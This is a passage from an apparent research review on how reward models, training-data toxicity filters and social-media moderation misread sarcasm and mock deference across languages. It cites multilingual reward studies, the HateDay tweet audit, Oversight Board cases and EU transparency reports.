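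Machine judges and reward models have often done better in English than in other languages, so one might translate everything into English before scoring. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on replies in Spanish, Russian, German and French, using a reward from a chatbot trained on English preferences. They compared three ways of using the reward and checked a sample of 100 pairs per language against GPT-4o's choices.

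| What the reward model scored | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Original prompt and original reply | 54–57% |
| English prompt and reply translated into English | 46–48% |
| English prompt and original reply | 61–69% |

With 100 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the scores for translated replies were no better than chance. When the researchers trained the chatbot on those scores, its performance fell in every language except English. They suspect that the translation, done by an LLM, distorted the replies. A better translator might have distorted them less.

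Better translation would not always help with mock deference. Even a fluent English translation would lose the polite verb ending that makes the question in Park's Korean example sound mocking.

The most successful method, which paired an English prompt with the original reply, might fail for the same reason. It worked well here partly because the prompts had been written in English and then translated, so the researchers could return to the original wording. A Korean user's sarcastic message has no English original, so a developer would have to translate it, and the reward model might then judge a good Korean reply against a message that no longer sounded sarcastic.

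*CroCo* reports better results from training on English preferences, provided that the replies stay in their own language. Chatbots wrote 64 replies to each prompt, and a reward model with a multilingual base, trained on English preferences, ranked them. The researchers then paired the best reply with a much worse one and trained the chatbot to favour the best one. After this training, one of the chatbots, EuroLLM-9B, beat its original version on open-ended tasks in all seven main languages tested.

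The language of the preference pairs made only a modest difference. For six languages, the researchers compared training EuroLLM-9B on English pairs with training it on pairs in the target language. Target-language pairs gave better results in German, French, Italian and Dutch, while English pairs did better in Danish and Spanish. The difference exceeded one point only in Italian (4.3 points) and Spanish (1.5).

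Because the method compares replies to the same prompt in the same language, it can tolerate a reward model that scores one language higher than another. Misreading irony does more damage because it changes which reply scores higher. The *CroCo* experiments give little evidence of how often that happens, because they used machine-translated prompts and European languages and did not directly measure ranking quality in each language.

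### What toxicity filters remove

Developers often filter toxic text out of the web pages and books on which a language model first trains. If the filter mistakes mock praise for toxic text, it removes it, and the model has fewer examples of political mockery to learn from. A filter that takes the praise literally does no direct harm at this stage, because it keeps the text without labeling the praise as sincere.

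Filters outside English vary in how much they remove. For the multilingual model *Apertus* (2025), developers scored documents in nine languages and removed the 5% with the highest toxicity scores in each. Because the share is the same for every language, if only 1% of a language's documents were toxic, at least four-fifths of those removed would be harmless. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi collection that instead uses a fixed cutoff, which set aside 498,892 documents, about 0.6% of the total.

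A filter trained on a model's labels can also learn that model's errors. The classifier used for *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection that includes historical texts in several languages, was trained on 600,000 passages labelled by a Llama model. People labelled only a small set, which the developers used to adjust the Llama model's instructions. A filter trained this way could remove harmless sarcasm, since the LLMs in *SarcasTraps* flagged more than half of the harmless sarcastic entries. Whether it would do so as often is untested.

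The best evidence about unintended losses comes from English dialects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. They found that 13 were more likely to remove texts in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, than texts in mainstream white American English.

The developers of C4, a large collection of web text, removed every page containing a word from a blocklist. This shrank the whole collection by about 8%, but removed 37% of the documents that software identified as African American Language. The filtering also made every measured dialect feature less common, including sentences such as "he running", which omit "is".

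The 37% figure is rough because the software often misidentified the dialect. Annotators found dialect features in fewer than half of the documents they checked, and many of the rest were lists of search terms or artists' names. The filtering also removed some text as intended, since the unfiltered version contained more text that annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyped.

Filters also remove text about other groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filters the reports described. The filters reduced harmful content but left groups vulnerable to discrimination even less well represented. A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A list of sexual words accounted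 for 77% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

Two annotators in the audit would have kept 88.5% of the filtered sentences in a sample of 500. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often filters are wrong. The annotators wanted to keep 54 sentences for the political viewpoints they expressed. One accused the Democratic Party of admitting foreigners to gain voters. All four training-data filters let it through, but three guardrails, which check the messages and replies of deployed chatbots, flagged it as unsafe.

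These findings apply only partly to mock deference. Filters can react to the visible features of dialect, and blocklists catch slurs and sexual terms, but "Thank you, Great Leader" would pass any list of offensive words. Filters that try to detect hostility are probably more likely to remove mock deference, especially when the same page contains open insults. None of these studies measured how much sarcasm or political mockery the filters removed.

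### Corrections that create new errors

Correcting one misreading can produce another. Lamparth and colleagues penalised long replies while training a small Llama model with a reward model. The replies became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change.

The researchers prove that average scores on a fixed set of replies can't show whether a bias has disappeared, moved elsewhere or been overcorrected. They recommend examining the replies a model produces after training and tracking several biases at once. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared.

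A penalty for literal readings could train a reward model to treat all praise as mock deference. The model would then classify the candlelight post correctly during the power cuts but misclassify a supporter's thanks at a lantern festival as a complaint. A test that contained only ironic posts would not detect this error.

Defences can also remove what they are meant to protect, as Larson's fluency check did with some witty replies. Larson then trained a chatbot with the remaining rewards, for predicted laughter, staying on topic and avoiding repetition. In 1,000 test conversations, the average combined score rose from 0.65 to 0.74, and the number of conversations scoring zero fell from 184 to 110. The humour component rose by only 0.009, below the target of 0.015 set in advance. Training mostly improved the other parts of the score, and no human judges checked whether the chatbot was funnier.

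A developer who discarded every preference pair on which annotators disagreed might get a similar result. The remaining labels would be cleaner, but many of the discarded pairs would be ironic, so the reward model would have few examples from which to learn irony.

Relabelling would preserve those pairs. If 2% of a dataset the size of Peng and colleagues' involved mock deference, people could check the 3,700 or so examples by hand. Finding them would be harder. Peng and colleagues could use an LLM to look for complaints after justified refusals because the request and the refusal were in the conversation. An LLM searching for mock deference would often lack the fact that made the praise insincere, and would tend to miss the same posts the annotators had misread.

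## Errors in deployed moderation

Research on moderation on live platforms has mostly counted hateful posts, moderators and appeals rather than sarcastic posts. It shows fairly well where moderation is weak outside English, and some published cases explain how a platform misread a political post. There is no comparable estimate of how often platforms misread mock deference.

### One day on Twitter

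Most hate speech test sets contain far more hate than a real platform does. To test classifiers on ordinary posts, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *HateDay* by sampling 240,000 tweets from everything posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. The sample had 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, where people mostly tweet in English. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

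The researchers tested publicly available classifiers, two small LLMs and Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. They measured average precision. To calculate it, you rank the tweets by the model's hate score, note the precision (the share of tweets so far that are hateful) at each hateful tweet, and average those values. If the only two hateful tweets rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 and then 2/4, so the average is 0.75. A random ranking would score about the same as the share of hateful tweets, which was below 2% in every sample.

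The table shows the average precision of the best model for each language, on existing research datasets and on the tweets from that day. Perspective was the best model in every language except German, although it did not officially support Turkish.

| Language | Research datasets | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| German | 64.3% | 19.3% |
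| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Turkish | 31.4% | 6.5% |

The five European languages averaged 23.1% on real tweets, and the other three averaged 9.3%. But English scored slightly lower than Arabic and Indonesian, and scores varied widely among English-speaking countries, from 9.1% in Kenya and 12.3% in the United States to 30.9% in Nigeria and 42.9% in India.

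Part of this variation comes from how rare hate was in each sample. About 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful, compared with 0.4% of the English-language ones, so a random ranking would have scored about four times higher on the Indian sample. The best models scored about 25 times higher than a random ranking on both samples. On the same rough calculation, the best Indonesian model beat chance by more than the best German one. The gap between European and other languages is therefore less clear than it looks from the averages, especially as some samples contained very few hateful tweets (31 in Kenya's).

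Insults caused many of the false alarms. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country. They made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best models scored highest. Models also gave high scores to tweets that only mentioned someone else's hate speech, and to replies that annotators couldn't judge without seeing the earlier message.

In ten of the 12 samples, political hate made up a larger share of the hate that models missed than of hate overall. Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups as hate, and these were much more common in the real tweets than in most research datasets. Models did better where the targets of hate in existing datasets resembled those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data made no significant difference. This is some evidence, though from only 12 samples, against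 the idea that better detection in a language mainly requires more data of the same type.

HateDay has no labels for sarcasm, so it measures gaps between languages, not how well models handle irony. But mockery of a president that includes swearing would usually belong in its "offensive" category, which the models often confused with hate. The candlelight post contains no rude words, so the same models would probably give it a low score whether or not they detected the sarcasm.

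### What disappeared after five months

A low score matters because platforms often use classifiers to decide which posts a person reviews. In a newer audit, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) examined 540,000 tweets from the same day and checked which were still online five months later. They used Twitter's own definition of hate, which was narrower and did not cover political groups. Under this definition, 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across the eight languages.

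Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, including those that users deleted themselves. After the researchers controlled for other features, hateful tweets were at most 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than non-hateful ones. For scams, the difference was 29 points.

The share of hateful tweets that disappeared ranged from three of 32 in Portuguese to 15 of 58 in English, but the differences between languages could be due to chance. Twitter seems to have left most hate online in every language studied. The company changed owners during the five months these figures cover, so they may not describe X today.

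The audit also tested GPT-5.1, which is newer than the LLMs in *SarcasTraps*. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. As with parody, this is hard to avoid because hateful tweets are rare. If a model wrongly flagged one in every hundred harmless tweets, these false alarms would outnumber all the hateful tweets by more than three to one.

Classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, so moderators could start there. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which three moderators review each tweet and each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour. They consider this more thorough than what platforms probably do, but it allows only 36 seconds per review.

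A moderation system that ranks posts for review by toxicity score would probably handle mock deference badly. Polite wording would rank many of the posts too low for a moderator to see. A moderator who did see one would have little time to check the context that reveals the sarcasm, such as whether a village had a power cut. By contrast, the Indian linguists who labelled American posts in Joshi and colleagues' study could look up unfamiliar references, such as Terri Schiavo.

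### Political posts that Meta removed by mistake

The Oversight Board reviews selected moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and can order the company to restore a post. The Board's decisions sometimes contain enough detail to tell whether software, a reviewer or the written policy was at fault.

In August 2023, a Dutch cartoonist posted a drawing of three Taliban men on a car crusher with distressed women beneath it. One man is pressing a button that lowers the crusher, and a meter is labelled "oppress-o-meter". Meta removed the cartoon under its policy on dangerous organisations, then restored it after the Oversight Board took up the case. The policy already allowed people to condemn such groups, so Meta misapplied it. It isn't clear from the decision whether software or a reviewer made the error. The caption was in English, which makes a language problem unlikely.

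Meta also removed a satirical post about Elon Musk under the same policy. The Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* describes an Instagram post with an invented conversation in which a user defends Hitler and the Ku Klux Klan, and Musk replies, "Looking into this". The author said the post criticised Musk for engaging with extremists. Meta presumably removed it because a person or an automated system took the extremist statements as the author's own. The written policy allowed satire that mocks the offending statements, so it was again not the main problem, and the decision again doesn't identify who or what misapplied it. The post was in English, so a shortage of data or moderators for the language can't explain the mistake.

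In the Musk decision, the Oversight Board repeated advice from an earlier case about a "two buttons" meme on Turkey and the Armenian genocide. It had told Meta to give moderators the opportunity and time to consult local teams about cultural background, and to encourage them to escalate a meme when they couldn't tell if it was satire. The advice addresses Meta's procedures more than the judgement of individual reviewers, and does not address faults in the software. Meta reported that it had followed the advice but published no evidence, so outsiders can't check. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response doesn't prove that Meta changed its practices.

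### When a platform bans praise

A moderation system that takes mock praise literally normally leaves the post online, but it may remove the post if the platform forbids praise of the person or group, as Meta did with the Taliban.

The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) concerns a popular Urdu-language newspaper in India. In January 2022, the newspaper reported on its Facebook page that a Taliban spokesman had announced schools and colleges for women and girls would reopen in March. Meta removed the post as praise of a terrorist organisation and penalised the page and its administrator.

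Software, reviewers and policy all contributed to the error. A Facebook user started to report the post but did not finish, which triggered a classifier. The classifier flagged the post as a possible violation and sent it to an Urdu-speaking reviewer, who removed it. A second Urdu-speaking reviewer rejected the newspaper's appeal. The post then entered the queue of High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO), a system Meta used to find and reverse wrongful removals. Automated scoring gave it a low priority, and none of HIPO's Urdu-speaking reviewers ever looked at it. There were fewer than 50 of these reviewers at the time, compared with about 230 million Urdu speakers.

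The reviewers' mistake was easy to make because the policy counted speaking positively about a banned group as praise. News reporting was allowed, but Meta removed posts by default when the user's intention was unclear. The Oversight Board said it understood why two reviewers had interpreted the post as praise. Both spoke Urdu, so more Urdu-speaking reviewers would not have prevented the first two errors, although they might have caught them later.

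Meta could not explain why the reviewers had failed to apply the exception for news. Its moderators recorded which rule a post broke but not their reasons. The records therefore didn't show whether a reviewer had misunderstood a post or had understood it and misapplied the rule.

If an Afghan teacher had written, "Three cheers for the Taliban, champions of girls' education!", a reviewer who took this literally would have removed it as praise under the 2022 policy. A reviewer who suspected sarcasm but wasn't sure would also have had to remove it, because the intention was unclear. None of the Board's cases described here is an example of this error, including the newspaper case, where the report was sincere. That case does suggest how the error could happen, but only with posts about the people and groups on such a list. Sarcastically thanking an ordinary mayor would not have broken this rule,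 even if Meta had taken the thanks literally.

### A slogan and a poem

A literal reading can also make protest look like a threat. The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) is about a July 2022 Facebook post that included a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and applied the words "marg bar" to him and his government. The Persian phrase literally means "death to", but protesters often use it to mean "down with". This is another case where the meaning depends on how people in one country use a phrase, although it is not mock deference, because nobody could mistake the words for praise.

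A reviewer removed the post as a threat of violence. The Oversight Board found that the reviewer had followed Meta's internal guidance, so the fault lay in the policy. Software then closed the author's appeal before anyone had read it. Meta later restored the post as newsworthy, though it maintained that the post had broken the rules, but the Board found that it had not. By then, the national hijab day that critics were protesting against had passed, and the restrictions on the author's account had expired.

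The Board also rejected a general rule that "marg bar" is harmless. The same words about the novelist Salman Rushdie could be a real threat, because a religious decree had called for his death and he had recently survived an attack. A classifier that learned to ignore the phrase would miss such threats, which is more dangerous than flagging harmless uses.

In a more recent case, Meta's reviewers saw only part of the post they were judging. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* concerns a Spanish poem that an Instagram user posted as eight images in January 2025, just before protests against President Javier Milei. The second image contained two slurs for gay and transgender people, which the poem used to criticise readers who felt safe because they belonged to neither group. Software flagged that image and sent it to a reviewer without the other seven. The reviewer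 removed it, and a second reviewer agreed.

The Oversight Board thought it almost impossible for a reviewer to reach the right decision without seeing the whole poem. The software worked roughly as intended when it flagged an image that contained real slurs, but Meta's review system then hid the context. The policy allowed slurs in speech that condemned discrimination, but internal guidance discouraged reviewers from using context to work out what a user meant, which the Board considered a separate obstacle. Meta said it does not ask reviewers to infer intent, but lets them consider it when it is "clear on the face of the content".

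That approach might work for mock politeness with an internal mismatch, but it excludes most mock deference with an external mismatch. A reviewer who followed it would have to treat the complaint about power cuts as thanks.

### Moderators by language

Europe's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each EU language. Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) gives figures from one of X's first reports. All 2,294 members of the moderation team were proficient in English, but only 81 spoke German, 52 French, 41 Portuguese and one Dutch.

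Languages with more posts need more moderators, so *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used data from the EU reports to compare moderator numbers relative to post volume. It found large gaps. According to The Media Leader, Portuguese on X had 9% as many moderators per post as English, and Arabic and Spanish each had 7%. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts. On YouTube, however, most of the languages covered had proportionately more moderators than English.

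Tonneau and colleagues simulated how much hate X's moderators could have handled at 2023 staffing levels. On average across six languages, prompt review would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Moderation would have made a meaningful difference in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators would have been enough for a large reduction in German, while Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many, because it had more tweets and the classifier ranked them less accurately.

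The researchers argue that better moderation is affordable, estimating that preventing 80% of engagement with hate in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. That estimate covers hate speech and assumes that moderators recognise it. Extra staff would help less with mock deference if they knew the language but not the local politics. For example, a moderator from Lisbon can read a Brazilian post but miss a joke about a mayor in Recife.

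Translation is a poor substitute for either kind of knowledge. In a survey reported in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English speakers who read translated Mandarin posts judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers who read the originals.

### Building moderation tools for low-resource languages

Interviews with people who build these systems suggest some reasons for the gaps. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports interviews with 22 specialists about their work on Tamil and other Indian languages, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Some had worked on safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

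Political language changes faster than the data used to train classifiers. A Swahili researcher said that people spread hatred around Kenya's 2007 election with the word *madoadoa* ("spots"). By the 2022 election, they had repurposed *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), the title of a popular song. Researchers had too little access to social media data to follow the change. Similarly, innocent words used in mock deference can acquire a hostile meaning in a single news cycle, which a classifier trained on last year's posts will miss.

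Some standard tools also lose the meaning of words before the text reaches a classifier. Many programs shorten words to a root so that different forms count as the same word. In Tamil, this turned a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into one meaning "sprout". Tamil, Swahili and Quechua express a lot of grammar through prefixes and word endings, so such errors are more likely than in English. A tool that removed polite endings in the same way would delete the only sign of sarcasm in Park's Korean example.

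Software for collecting posts often mistook mixed-language text, or local languages written in Latin letters, for English. Several specialists blamed money more than technology. One, a former Meta employee, said the safety team prioritized the United States because most of the company's revenue came from Western markets. A Quechua linguist said that Google, when approached, had proposed unpaid work.

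These are informed opinions, not measurements. People who struggle to get data and funding also have reason to stress those problems. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied moderation in the same four languages over 18 months, using interviews and a survey of 562 frequent social media users. The two projects are not fully independent, because Elswah worked on both.

The closest account of mock deference in deployed moderation comes from Thailand. Fulcrum's *When AI Becomes Less Intelligent Beyond the English-speaking World*, a 2025 commentary, describes protesters who criticised the monarchy through food metaphors and fictional characters. It reports that moderation software either missed the criticism or flagged unrelated posts, but gives no figures or example posts. The protesters may have welcomed the software's failure to detect their criticism, since it left their posts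 online.

### What platforms report about their own accuracy

Since July 2025, EU rules have required large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in a standard format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first of these reports, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives overall figures for six platforms and shows whether each platform broke its figures down by language, as the rules require.

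| Platform | Precision | Recall | EU languages reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96.0% | 52.0% | All 24 |
| Instagram | 97.0% | 73.0% | All 24 |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | None, reported by country |
| Snapchat | 94.0% | 95.0% | None, reported by country |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 86.4% | 0.15% | None, reported by country |

YouTube's moderation system was 98.9% accurate overall, but by YouTube's own figures it caught only 15 in every 10,000 violations. High accuracy means little here because violations are rare, as are mock-polite uses of *hehe*.

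The better figures are hard to interpret. X's recall is 98.7%, yet 80% of hateful tweets remained online in 2023. The two figures cover different years and rules, and X may also count violations differently. Trujillo and colleagues found other oddities in X's data, such as decisions marked as manual that were made almost instantly after a post appeared.

Even accurately reported figures would miss most errors on mock deference. To calculate recall, a platform has to know which posts broke its rules, and it normally relies on reviewers to identify them. If both the reviewer and the classifier take sarcastic thanks literally, the platform records a correct decision. The figures also combine all types of violation, from spam to threats. They cover only the EU's official languages, so platforms don't have to report results for Turkish, Persian, Urdu or Chinese.

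### Which errors lead to an appeal

Appeals can prove that an error happened, but they are a poor guide to how often errors happen. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, independent dispute bodies in the EU reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. That figure covers only resolved disputes, so it is not the error rate for all moderation decisions.

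Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. If users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 1% of the others, the appeals body will receive 100 justified appeals and 95 unjustified ones. It will overturn 51% of the removals it reviews, although only 5% of all removals were wrong. The overturn rate could be about the same on a platform that was wrong half the time and whose users were all equally likely to appeal.

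The Oversight Board's cases are even more selective, because the Board chooses a few appeals that raise important questions. Every case described here ended with the post back online. Meta's software had closed some appeals without review, including the one about "marg bar Khamenei", so users had to persist to reach the Board.

Even a complete record of appeals would contain almost no cases of mock deference taken literally, except where the platform bans praise of the target. Meta removed a post after taking "death to Khamenei" literally, so the author could appeal. But a platform that takes "Thank you, Great Leader" literally usually leaves the post up. The author receives no notice, has no reason to complain, and may never learn that the software classified the post as support for the government. A censor looking for false praise, as Chinese officials do, would have more reason to notice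 these errors.

Hostile over-readings lead to removals, but users may not want to appeal. An appeal usually means explaining that the praise was sarcastic, which gives up the deniability that made it safe to post. The Dutch cartoonist could openly describe his drawing as satire about the Taliban, but a civil servant who had sarcastically congratulated a president might prefer to let the removal stand.

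A random sample like HateDay includes posts whether or not anyone complained about them, so it avoids selecting for complaints. Researchers could add sarcasm labels to the 540,000 tweets in the later audit, whose hate labels and outcomes are already public. However, they would have to retrieve the text from X and could not get tweets that have disappeared, including any that Twitter wrongly removed. The sample might also be too small. If one tweet in 1,000 were mock deference, the 30,000 randomly chosen tweets in each language would contain only about 30 examples, and annotators would have to recognise them.
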